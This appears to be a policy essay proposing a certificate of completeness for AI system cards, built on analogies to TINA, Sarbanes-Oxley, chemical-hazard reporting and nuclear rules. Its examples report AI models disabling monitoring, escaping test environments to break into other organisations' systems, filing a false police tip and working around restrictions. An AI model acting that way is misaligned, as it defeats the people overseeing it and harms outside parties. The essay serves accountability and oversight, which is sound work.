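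A company that cares only about money will leave out a fact if the gain is larger than the penalty it expects on average. The penalty therefore deters the omission only if:

chance of detection × sanction > gain from omitting

The chance of detection here includes the chance that someone can prove the omission. The sanction is everything the company loses when caught, including any gain it has to give back.

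Suppose Larkfield would gain $500 million by leaving out the red team's finding that its model switched off monitoring. That is a little over five weeks of sales at $400 million a month. The gain and the detection rates in the table are illustrative.

| Chance of detection | Sanction must exceed | Share of Larkfield's yearly revenue | Equivalent in maximum California penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
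| 50% | $1 billion | 5% | 1,000 |
| 10% | $5 billion | 25% | 5,000 |
| 1% | $50 billion | 250% | 50,000 |

The penalties in current AI laws are mostly far too small for a case like this. California's maximum of $1 million per violation wouldn't deter Larkfield even if detection were certain. The European Union could fine it about $600 million for an incomplete answer to the Commission, which would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 83%. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would deter gains of up to $60 million. Shareholders can sue for larger sums, but only over some kinds of omission.

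TINA's basic remedy also fails this test. A contractor that hides a $1 million saving has to repay $1 million plus interest if caught, so it still profits on average unless it is almost certain to be caught. Triple damages make hiding the saving unprofitable only if the chance of detection is above one in three. Pentagon auditors now check so few certificates that most contractors must have other reasons to be honest, such as fear of prosecution or of losing future contracts.

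Raising the chance of detection is usually better than raising the penalty. A court might well refuse to impose a $50 billion fine for one omission. But if auditors have a 10% chance of finding the omission and an employee has an independent 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 37%, and the sanction needed falls to about $1.35 billion.

Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence, because a company that might pay even if it is honest has less to gain from honesty. If auditors catch 10% of guilty developers but also wrongly penalise 2% of honest ones, dishonesty raises a developer's chance of being penalised by only 8 percentage points. Larkfield's sanction would then have to exceed $6.25 billion instead of $5 billion.

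Who receives the money also matters. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studied damages that a seller pays to the buyer in proportion to the overpayment. If these damages are too small to deter, increasing them can reduce disclosure. In the example with six developers, suppose the bank has a one-in-four chance of discovering an omission and would then collect twice what it overpaid. A silent developer's model now comes with a possible payout, so the bank will pay about $55.7 million instead of $52.5 million. A developer with a model worth $54 million, which would previously have published its result, now does better by hiding it. A fine paid to the state avoids this problem because customers can't expect to collect it.

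The person who signs the certificate may be easier to deter than the company. If an executive would earn an extra $2 million from an early release and had a 10% chance of being caught, the personal loss from being caught would have to exceed $20 million to deter them. Few employees could pay that, but many would consider a prison sentence or the end of their career at least as bad.

### A reason not to test

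A certificate makes it harder to hide a bad result, which also makes it less attractive to run the test.

Without a certificate, a developer that tests can expect $90 million for a top model, $60 million for a middle one and $52.5 million for a bottom one, whose result it would hide. The average is $67.5 million. A developer that doesn't test gets $52.5 million, so the test is worth $15 million. With a certificate that everyone believes, a developer can expect $60 million on average whether or not it tests, so Larkfield would have no reason to spend even $1 million on the test just to make this sale.

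Polinsky and Shavell find the same effect in a more general model. In this model, a firm with a duty to disclose still gains something from testing, because knowing its product's risk helps it set a better price, but it always gains less than it would under voluntary disclosure. The duty means that buyers learn more of what firms know but firms learn less about their products, so either rule can be better for society.

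Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to requiring sellers to disclose. In his analysis, voluntary disclosure leads to too much investigation, and buyers rather than sellers may need the right to keep quiet. An example is an oil company that has surveyed a farm it wants to buy. With dangerous AI models, though, too little testing is a much bigger worry than too much.

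The developers that most need to test may be the least willing to do so. Bar-Gill and Porat describe a homeowner who suspects that underground water is threatening the foundations. If the law makes sellers disclose what they find, this owner may sell the house as an ordinary one without hiring a surveyor.

Suppose Larkfield's engineers have seen some odd behaviour and think the model has a 60% chance of being bottom grade, a 30% chance of being middle and a 10% chance of being top. If Larkfield tests and discloses, it can expect $45 million. If it doesn't test, and the bank doesn't know about the engineers' suspicions, Larkfield gets $60 million. Larkfield would lose $15 million on average by running the test, even if the test were free.

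But a developer can't easily stay ignorant. It needs to know whether its model works, and a model that evades monitoring may endanger the developer's own staff. The odd behaviour is also likely to be in its logs. If the certificate covers incidents as well as formal tests, Larkfield has to disclose the transcripts that made its engineers suspicious, and the bank can ask why nobody followed them up.

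### Saying too much, or saying it to a lawyer

Developers could also respond to liability by handing over everything. One person spending five minutes on each of Larkfield's 40,000 test transcripts would need more than 3,300 hours to read them all. An AI system could search them much faster, but the reader would still have to know what to ask.

A company can also have a law firm order the most worrying tests. American law keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential when they concern legal advice, and gives some protection to material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Telling a lawyer about the underlying facts doesn't make those facts secret, but the company can still argue for years about which parts of a test report are legal advice.

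Staff may also write defensively. They could replace "The model disabled its monitor in 3 of 10 tasks" with "some runs showed behaviour that may warrant further study", which is harder to call false and much less useful.

### Required tests

Requiring the important tests is the most direct way to counter the incentive not to test. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control what firms investigate, it should also make them disclose what they find. Requiring a test also lets the bank know that Larkfield has a result, so unravelling can work again.

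But regulators know too little to require every useful test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who have to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test how their products resist a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. An AI rule might similarly require 200 short monitoring tests and miss the long coding tasks in which Larkfield's model caused trouble. Letting outside evaluators choose some of the tests would help, because the developer couldn't prepare for all of them.

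Required tests also make it harder to bury a result, because readers know which result to look for. If the law requires the certified record to include the prompts and the model's answers, no matter who ordered the test, a company gains little by sending the work through a law firm. Required tests do less to prevent vague writing, although a table of results leaves less room for it than a paragraph does.

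### Safe harbours for prompt correction

A penalty large enough to deter lies can also deter a company from correcting an honest mistake. Suppose the penalty is $5 billion and Larkfield discovers after release that it miscounted a test. Correcting the count would cost it $100 million in sales. If it keeps quiet, it has a 10% chance of being caught, for an expected cost of $500 million. Correcting the count is therefore cheaper, unless doing so triggers the $5 billion penalty. A safe harbour, which protects a company from the penalty if it meets certain conditions, would solve this problem.

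The safe harbour should cover only facts that the company didn't know when it signed, and the company should have to prove it didn't know them. If every omission had a 30-day grace period, Larkfield could earn $400 million from a deliberate omission before correcting it.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours that would protect outside testers and auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions if they disclosed problems responsibly and didn't misuse sensitive information. A safe harbour for developers' corrections could have similar conditions.

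*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests giving developers a limited time to point out factual errors in an evaluator's report. This is sensible for the evaluator's mistakes, but the safe harbour for Larkfield's own omissions should close before Larkfield sees the draft. Otherwise Larkfield could wait and correct only the omissions the evaluator had found.

A safe harbour does little to encourage a company to run a test it would rather avoid. But it should reduce defensive writing and document dumping, because staff can state a finding plainly and correct an honest error later.

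### Liability that does not depend on knowledge

TINA's "reasonably available" standard already covers facts that a company's negotiators didn't know, but if nobody ran a test, there is no result to disclose. The standard may also encourage dumping, because a company that can't be sure what it has missed will want to hand over everything. A lower penalty for companies that searched carefully would reduce this incentive.

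Strict liability for harm goes further by making the developer pay for the damage its model causes, whatever it knew and however careful it was. Suppose Larkfield expects its model to cause $20 million of damage to customers on average, and a $5 million test would help it prevent half of that. Under strict liability, the test saves Larkfield $10 million in damages, so the company should run it even if no law requires it to. If Larkfield had to pay only for dangers it knew about, the same test could increase what it owed.

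Ordinary negligence rules don't have this effect in Polinsky and Shavell's model. In making the product, firms take the care that courts require, so they aren't liable for the harm and have the same reasons to avoid testing as before. A court could treat a failure to test as careless, but it would first have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run.

Strict liability can also make firms want to warn people clearly. Polinsky and Shavell point out that customers' precautions benefit a firm that has to pay for harm. Larkfield would want the bank to know not to use the model for long coding tasks, and a vague sentence on page 171 wouldn't make that clear.

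The threat of liability works best for damage that Larkfield can afford to pay for and that victims can trace to its model. If an accident could cost $500 billion, a company worth $100 billion has at most $100 billion to lose, so it will treat the danger as smaller than it is. Required tests therefore matter most for the worst dangers, because strict liability gives developers too little reason to look for them.

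## What happened when companies had to certify accounts and report hazards

US law also makes companies certify their accounts, report chemical hazards and give the nuclear regulator complete information. There is mixed evidence that certifying accounts changes what companies reveal, and stronger evidence that having to report chemical hazards does. A 1991 amnesty led chemical companies to hand over hazard studies they should have reported earlier, but DuPont, which took part, still held back some of its most worrying data.

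### Executives who sign the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, with each annual and quarterly report, that as far as they know the report contains no material falsehood and omits nothing needed to keep its statements from being misleading. They must also certify that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls and about any fraud by managers, however small.

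Section 906 requires another certificate. An executive who knowingly signs a false one faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification was wilful.

The best-known test of what such a signature adds comes from an order that the Securities and Exchange Commission issued on June 27, 2002, a month before the Act. It required the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by August 14. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) examined how investors reacted. If investors had learned anything new from the certificates, the shares of companies that signed should have risen compared with the market, and the shares of companies that missed the deadline should have fallen. The study found no real reaction in either group. Haslem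 explained that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad", Florida State University (2007) reported.

Chang and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, studied the same order and found the opposite. On average, shares of companies that certified rose more than the market would explain, which suggests that the oath made their accounts more believable. Shares of the 42 bank holding companies under the order also gained about 0.3% to 0.6% on the day they certified. Most of that gain came from banks that certified before the deadline, and it varied with features that affect how easily outsiders can judge a bank, such as its size and amount of risky lending.

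The effect on share prices was therefore small, if it existed at all. But investors in 2002 already had audited accounts and professional analysts, while readers of a system card have much less to go on, so they could learn more from a believable certificate. The share-price studies also can't show whether executives found and corrected errors before they signed. If the order led them to do so, it worked, even if the signatures didn't affect share prices.

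Vermeer (2014), in *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?*, found that companies whose executives voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their reported profits. However, honest executives may have been more willing to sign, in which case forcing the others to sign might not have made them more honest.

India offers a better comparison, because a 2013 law required executives to certify annual accounts but not quarterly ones. A company that earns a profit of 1,990 million rupees may be tempted to report 2,000 million. If many companies do this, too many profit figures have a zero as their second digit and too few have a nine. After the law, this pattern faded from annual profits but not from quarterly ones. This is consistent with certification working, but the same law changed other things too, such as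 how often companies have to replace their auditors.

Prosecutors have rarely won convictions for false certification. The first chief executive they charged with it was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had inflated its profits for years. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified against him. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

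The two finance chiefs who had signed false certificates could not plead ignorance, because they had worked on the numbers themselves. An AI developer's chief executive may never have heard what the red team found, so a certificate signed only by the chief executive would be easy to disown. The people who ran the tests should also sign for their own parts.

### A duty to report chemical hazards

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. EPA now interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces this duty to a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose evidence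 of dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers.

A company may have to report a chemical before it is sure that the chemical is dangerous. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion itself. If a chemical causes a significant increase in tumours in rats, the company should consider reporting this at once, even if it thinks other evidence outweighs the result. It also can't dismiss the result on the grounds that the chemical is still in the laboratory and nobody is exposed.

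Alarming early results from AI tests would fit section 8(e) better than the Truth in Negotiations Act (TINA). In the dispute over helicopter flares, TINA did not require Alloy Surfaces to disclose its cost sheets because they mixed facts with estimates. Under section 8(e), a company must report a finding that points to a danger, even if experts still disagree about what the finding means.

By 1991 EPA had found that some companies were wrongly discounting serious results. Companies complained that the penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. A search might turn up only evidence against the company, and at the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day, a study it had held back for a year could cost it more than $9 million.

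### The 1991 amnesty

EPA responded with a one-time offer. A company could sign up by May 2, 1991, search its files and submit what it should have reported. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million in total, and EPA would not seek further penalties for reporting those studies late.

The cap gave companies a good reason to be thorough. A company with 300 unreported animal studies would have owed $1.8 million at the standard rate, but the cap limited the total to $1 million. After reaching the cap, a company could report more studies at no extra charge. If it left out a study that EPA later decided was reportable, it faced the ordinary penalties.

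Companies originally had until late October to finish. EPA later allowed extensions for companies with many records, but looked unfavourably on requests from those that had not yet submitted anything. This encouraged companies to send in studies as they found them instead of waiting for the search to end.

A company official then had to certify that the information in the final report was "true, accurate, and complete". For any part the official could not check personally, the certificate covered the work of the staff who had checked it. But the certificate applied to the information in the report and did not plainly state that the company had submitted every reportable study. A certificate for AI disclosures should explicitly state that the company has submitted everything it had to report.

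By 1996 EPA had reached settlements with 123 companies, according to its *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment*. The agency received 25,222 notices under section 8(e) from 1977 to mid-December 2025. This total includes the amnesty studies but doesn't count them separately. The payments indicate a minimum number of amnesty studies. Several companies paid the full $1 million, each of which must have submitted at least 67 studies if all concerned humans, or 167 if none did, so these companies alone must have submitted hundreds.

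The number of studies submitted late shows that the large penalty in the law had not made companies report on time. The amnesty made reporting cheaper, and EPA announced that it would actively pursue companies that did not join. We can't tell how much each of these contributed to the late submissions, or how many studies companies still held back.

A later case suggests that capping penalties can lead companies to disclose serious findings. Hewlett-Packard settled a 1998 complaint by agreeing to audit its other sites, with its total liability for the audit capped at $600,000. It paid the full amount and submitted nine reports of substantial risk. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each report would have been a million-dollar case without the cap. EPA also toughened its penalty policy for companies that failed to give notice of chemical exports. The industry's trade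 association then organized a joint effort in which companies disclosed more than 10,000 such violations. Missing export notices are less serious than hidden cancer studies, but these disclosures also followed a real threat of enforcement.

An AI law could begin with a similar amnesty. Developers have years of test results and incidents that they never published, and without an amnesty, their first certificates would force them to confess or lie. The amnesty would need a short deadline, a small fine for each omission they disclose, and full penalties for anything they still withhold.

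### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont joined the amnesty and settled under it in October 1996. But EPA did not have some of the company's most important data on PFOA, a chemical DuPont had used for Teflon products at a West Virginia plant since 1951.

In 1981 DuPont obtained blood samples showing that PFOA passed from pregnant workers to their babies. EPA had only animal evidence of this. DuPont also learned in the 1980s that PFOA levels in the drinking water of homes near its plant exceeded the company's own safety guideline. In 1997 EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's waste permit, and DuPont left the 1981 data out of its answer. EPA received the data in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents while suing the company on behalf of local residents.

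EPA filed its first complaint against DuPont in July 2004. During the settlement talks, the company delivered 41 boxes of documents. EPA already had most of the contents, but it found three rat studies that it believed DuPont should have reported in 1997.

The case ended in 2005 with a $10.25 million penalty for eight alleged violations. DuPont also agreed to spend $6.25 million on research into how its products break down and on safer chemistry teaching in local schools. EPA's memorandum on the settlement describes the penalty as the largest the agency had ever obtained in an administrative case. It was still far below the theoretical maximum of $183.8 million for the 1981 data alone, because DuPont had several arguments that could have reduced that figure:

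| What a judge might have decided | Maximum penalty for withholding the 1981 data |
|---|---|
| DuPont owes the full daily rate for almost 20 years | $183.8 million |
| Only the five years before the complaint count | $16.6 million |
| All the years count, but the omission did not directly disrupt EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| DuPont wins both of these arguments | about $0.55 million |
| EPA sued too late | nothing |

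(The fourth figure is a calculation from EPA's numbers.)

DuPont was prepared to argue that EPA already had similar data from animals and that the 1981 results merely confirmed them. EPA expected to win on this point, but no judge had ever imposed the full daily rate under section 8(e).

The time limit is a bigger problem for a rule about omissions, because a company may escape the penalty by hiding a fact until the limit has passed. An AI law should therefore count the time limit from when the regulator learns about the omission.

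The amnesty also weakened EPA's case. Over five years the agency had issued several notices, letters and waivers about which kinds of environmental contamination companies had to report. DuPont argued that EPA had given up its right to penalise it for the missing water data. The judge had "great difficulty making sense" of the documents, and EPA agreed to calculate that part of the penalty only up to 1996. An amnesty should have one set of terms that clearly states what the company still has to report while it is searching.

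EPA had to show only that DuPont held information pointing to a substantial risk and did not report it. It did not have to show that PFOA had made anybody ill, that a customer had relied on DuPont's silence or that someone had paid too much. This is a big advantage over TINA, under which the Air Force lost its case about jet engines because it could not prove reliance.

EPA also wrote that companies had sent in significantly more reports since it filed the complaint. If so, suing one prominent company prompted others to disclose more. But the agency gave no numbers, and it was defending the size of its settlement.

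### Notices that wait for a reader

About 35 companies now send EPA roughly 550 chemical risk notices a year. In October 2025 the agency announced that it had cleared a backlog of about 3,000, as the occupational health association AIHA reported in *EPA Addresses Backlog of Chemical Risk Notifications* (2025). That is more than five years of notices at the current rate. Staff referred more than 900 of the backlogged notices to other parts of the agency.

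EPA automatically publishes notices that contain no confidential information, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, so the public can read them without waiting for the agency's staff. Some companies also act before EPA does. Many have told the agency that they warned workers, changed labels or stopped production because of the data they submitted, though EPA doesn't give a count.

But a regulator can receive information about a danger much more easily than it can act on it. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) found that EPA had used the Act to control only nine chemicals in almost 18 years, partly because the agency had to show that the benefits of a restriction outweighed its costs. Even if Larkfield, the invented developer, submitted a perfect certificate, an AI regulator would still need staff to read it and the power to stop a release.

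Section 8(e) also does not require companies to test their chemicals. GAO cites a 1984 study that found no information on health effects for almost 80% of the chemicals it sampled. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that the law excuses companies from researching most of the harm they may cause. EPA notes that large and medium-sized companies submit nearly all the notices, mainly because they can afford the testing. A company may therefore report nothing because its chemicals are safer or because it knows less about them.

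### Complete information for the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants in the United States. Its rule on the *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) requires anything a company gives the Commission to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records the company has to keep, even if it never sends them in. For AI, such a rule could cover Larkfield's test logs as well as its system card.

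Companies must also tell the NRC within two working days about other information with significant implications for public safety. But they violate this requirement only if they fail to report information they have themselves identified as significant. A company that leaves a worrying result unexamined may therefore have nothing to report. TINA's "reasonably available" standard is stricter, since a contractor can be liable for failing to disclose an unopened quote in a locked box.

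The best-known enforcement case concerned Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC wanted the plant inspected by the end of the year for cracks on top of the reactor vessel. The operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, asked for more time and gave the NRC a misleading account of its earlier inspections. The NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the vessel's thick steel lid down to a thin inner lining.

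The NRC fined the operator $5.45 million for several violations, including giving the agency incomplete and inaccurate information. In a 2006 agreement that spared it from prosecution, the operator admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC and agreed to pay $28 million. Juries later convicted two people who had worked at the plant. Prosecutors relied on the general law against false statements to the government, so the NRC's own rule was only one source of legal risk for those who misled the agency.

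The government could punish the omission even though nobody had been hurt and no radiation had escaped, because the omission had affected a decision about safety. But the case also shows how much a regulator with good access can miss when a company leaves something out. The NRC keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant, yet the lid had been corroding for years. Evaluators who work inside AI companies could miss things in the same way.

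*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it compares, because an accident in either could cost more than the industry could pay. It cites research on Japan before the Fukushima disaster that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. The NRC's rule requires companies to volunteer a fact only if they decide it is significant, and the Japanese findings are a good reason not to copy it.

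### The closest match for AI safety

Section 8(e) comes closest to a rule for safety information when the harm from omitting it is hard to price. The duty to report depends on evidence of danger, so the regulator does not have to put a monetary value on the omission or wait for an accident.

| Rule | What the company must disclose | Must the government prove a loss? | Main weakness for AI safety |
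|---|---|---|---|
| TINA | Facts that affect a price | Yes, to recover an overcharge | A system card has no price to reduce |
| Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | Facts needed to keep financial reports from misleading | No, for criminal penalties | The signer may not know what staff found |
| Section 8(e) | Evidence of a substantial risk | No | No required tests or routine audits |
| NRC rule | Complete information in submissions and required records, plus hazards the company has identified | No | The company can avoid identifying a hazard |

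Suppose each rule applied to Larkfield's system card and its red team's finding that the model switched off monitoring. Under a rule like Sarbanes-Oxley, a chief executive who had not heard about the finding could honestly certify a card that omitted it. Under the NRC's rule, that card would be incomplete if Larkfield submitted it. If Larkfield submitted no card, it would have to report the finding only once it had identified the finding as significant.

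Under a rule like section 8(e), Larkfield would have to report the finding whether or not it published a card. EPA considers a company to have information once it reaches an employee who can appreciate its significance, so the red team's knowledge would be enough. Larkfield could not wait for more tests to settle how dangerous the behaviour was, or withhold the finding because only its own staff were using the model.

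Section 8(e) lacks some of TINA's best features. Companies report individual hazards but don't regularly certify that, as of a fixed date, they have reported them all. EPA doesn't routinely audit their files either, and it learned about DuPont's 1981 data only because a private lawyer had sued. An AI rule could require companies to report evidence of danger, sign a dated certificate that their reports are complete, and give an auditor the right to see their records.

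It would also need larger penalties. The highest rate EPA used to calculate the maximum penalty for DuPont's 1981 data was $27,500 a day. At that rate, hiding the red team's finding for a year would cost Larkfield about $10 million, which it earns in less than five hours.

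## A certificate for a system card, drafted and tested

No published proposal seems to ask AI developers to certify that their safety disclosures omit nothing important, though several include parts of the idea.

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) compares AI developers with the companies whose accounting failures led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, because developers report on their own safety tests and nobody is personally liable for misrepresenting the results. It proposes personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. But executives who sign under Sarbanes-Oxley certify that a report isn't false or misleading, so copying that certification directly would do little about subjects a system card never mentions.

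*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes that a system card list every safety and security issue the developer fixed in that version. This would reveal a lot, but a developer could keep an issue off the list by not fixing it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that selective disclosure is harder to keep up if a model's card, acceptable-use policy and licence all have to agree. However, the three would still agree if the developer left an incident out of all of them.

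The closest existing practice is the "assurance checklist", a new list of questions that OpenAI answered when METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results on capabilities and monitoring were not misleading. But a checklist covers only what the evaluator thinks to ask about, and METR can't fine a company for a wrong answer.

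### The wording

The draft below is new and adapts TINA's certificate to a system card. The "safety file" is a confidential record the developer gives a regulator when releasing the model.

> **Certificate of completeness for [model]**
>
> **Contents.** The safety file contains every safety fact about this model and its checkpoints that was reasonably available to us. A safety fact is one that a prudent evaluator would expect to significantly affect a decision to release, use or restrict the model. The system card is a fair summary of the file.
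>
> **Cutoff.** This certificate is true as of [time and date of release].
>
> **Search.** We searched our records and asked everyone who tested the model, inside or outside the company, what was missing. The file describes the search.
>
> **Exclusions.** The file may omit opinions, but not the facts behind them. The card may omit trade secrets and dangerous details, but it marks each omission.
>
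> **Corrections.** We will correct the file and the card within 15 days of learning anything that significantly changes a conclusion in the card.
>
> **Signatures.** The chief executive signs for the whole certificate, and each testing lead signs for their own tests.

Each clause responds to something that worked or failed under TINA:

| Clause | Reason |
|---|---|
| Contents | TINA's "prudent buyer or seller" test stops a contractor from leaving out a fact just because its own staff thought it unimportant. |
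| Fair summary | Under TINA, a contractor can't bury a fact in a roomful of records and call it disclosed. |
| Cutoff | TINA uses the day of the price agreement, which both sides can see, so the contractor can't choose a date just before the bad news. |
| Search | TINA doesn't require a sweep, so some contractors may skip it. |
| Exclusions | Alloy Surfaces could keep back cost sheets that mixed facts with estimates, so the draft excludes only the opinions and keeps the records under them. |
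| Corrections | TINA's duty stops at the price agreement, which suits a single purchase but not a model that people use for a year. |
| Signatures | A contracts manager can sign TINA's certificate without knowing what the purchasing department heard last week. |

Safety facts would include every run of a relevant test, the scores of discarded checkpoints and any period when a safeguard was off. The company would be liable for an omission even if its executives didn't know about it, as under TINA. The people who sign should be personally liable only if they knew the certificate was false or didn't care whether it was true. Otherwise, few testers would agree to sign.

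### A full file and a public card

The draft certificate covers both the public system card and a confidential file. A contractor gives its TINA data to one buyer in confidence, whereas a system card goes to everyone, including competitors and people who want to misuse the model. If the certificate covered only the card, a developer would have to publish everything to make it true, including the prompts that defeat its safeguards. If it covered only the confidential file, the public would learn nothing new.

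The full file should go to a regulator, because the developer can't dismiss it and it can have the power to delay a release. But a government office can easily fall behind on its reading, as EPA did with its backlog of 3,000 chemical notices. Independent auditors with access to the company's other records should therefore check the file for the regulator. Where no regulator exists yet, an evaluator such as METR could hold the file instead.

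Others have suggested similar arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors publish summarised or redacted reports and give the full versions to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants developers to file confidential quarterly disclosures with the federal government about the automation of AI research. A confidential filing would be especially useful there because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on that subject to avoid helping competitors.

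Developers may worry that the government will leak their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that if the government promises to keep a company's trade secrets confidential and then discloses them, it may owe the company compensation. A statute should make that promise explicitly and exempt the file from public-records requests.

But compensation can't undo a leak of instructions for making a weapon. Records containing the most dangerous details should stay on the developer's premises, where the auditor can read them. The file would identify each record and describe its contents. TINA similarly lets a contractor identify data in writing instead of handing them over.

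The card then has to be a fair summary of a file that its readers can't see. An auditor could test this by asking whether someone who read the file would reach a significantly different conclusion on any main subject than someone who read only the card. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has a file with these three records:

- **Prompts that got past its biological safeguard in 12 of 50 attempts.** The card gives the 12 and the 50, and states that Larkfield is withholding the prompts because they are dangerous.
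- **A secret training method that later cut this to 2 in 50.** The card gives the new result and states that the method is a trade secret.
- **Notes showing that testers spent only two days on the second round, compared with three weeks on the first.** The card has to include this, since it makes the improvement less convincing and reveals nothing that a competitor or criminal could use.

A company can have good reasons to hide how it did something, but it rarely needs to hide how well a safeguard worked. Sometimes the result is sensitive, such as how much AI speeds up a company's research, but the company can still publish a rounded number. Anthropic could have written that its speed-up was roughly two, as METR suggested, without publishing the measurements behind it.

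The auditor should also publish a sentence on whether the redactions matter, as METR already does. When METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Four competitors accepted this arrangement, so it is probably practical for other developers.

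Anthropic has also practised a rough version of the two levels. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of misbehaviour on real websites but did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The company explained this choice, notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. Under the draft, Anthropic would also have to give a regulator the complete written record, so that someone could check whether the public version was fair.

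### Testing the draft on real episodes

Nobody had signed such a certificate in 2026, so no company breached one. The table applies the draft certificate to five episodes as if the developers had signed it for their models and risk reports.

| Episode | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Would the developer have breached the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Probably, for the released models |
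| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | After the July report | September 9 | Probably |
| False police tip | July 18 | By October 7 | October 9 | Not at release; possibly later |
| Examples withheld from the risk report | By August | By August | October 20, through METR and without details | Probably, on fair summary |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | By July 21 | By July 21 | July 21 | Not by a release certificate alone |

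On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests on July 23 and found three break-ins by the following day. It notified its testing partner and the affected organisations on July 27 and published its report on July 30.

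Anthropic disclosed the incidents quickly once it found them. But the certificate concerns what was reasonably available when Anthropic released each model, and the earliest of these incidents dated from April. The search found all three in about a day. Aerojet lost a TINA case over quotes that nobody had taken out of a locked box, so not having read the transcripts would be a weak defence. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly.

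The company could reply that it had no reason to look because it believed the test machines were offline. That belief should reduce the penalty but probably wouldn't make the certificate true. If Anthropic ran the tests of Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 before it released those models, their certificates would have been wrong. The third incident involved an internal research model, which only a certificate for internal use would have covered.

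The fourth incident is a clearer breach. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, and Anthropic released the finished model in February. Anthropic's July search also missed it.

It is harder to tell whether the correction came on time. Anthropic noticed the gap in its search in August and then found the fourth incident. It published an update on its security work on August 31 but did not disclose the incident until September 9. Under a 15-day limit, the disclosure was late if Anthropic had found the incident before August 25.

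Anthropic also changed its explanation of the first three incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the models believed. The July explanation was a judgment, so it would not have breached the certificate. But the experiments that changed Anthropic's mind produced new facts, and the 15 days would have started when it got the results.

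But a company shouldn't have to finish its analysis within 15 days. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on October 23. Under the draft, Anthropic could have met the August 19 deadline with a short note on the model's system card linking to the institute's report, and still published the full assessment in October.

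On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on October 7, almost 12 weeks later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Anthropic published its report two days after notifying them.

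Anthropic had released Haiku 4.5 in 2025, so a certificate issued then couldn't have covered the tip. Only the duty to correct could apply, and one piece of spam probably wouldn't change any conclusion in a system card. But most of the cases in Anthropic's October report followed the same pattern, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task. A prudent evaluator might well want to know about that pattern. Anthropic would have breached the draft if the pattern contradicted the card and Anthropic had recognised it before September 24.

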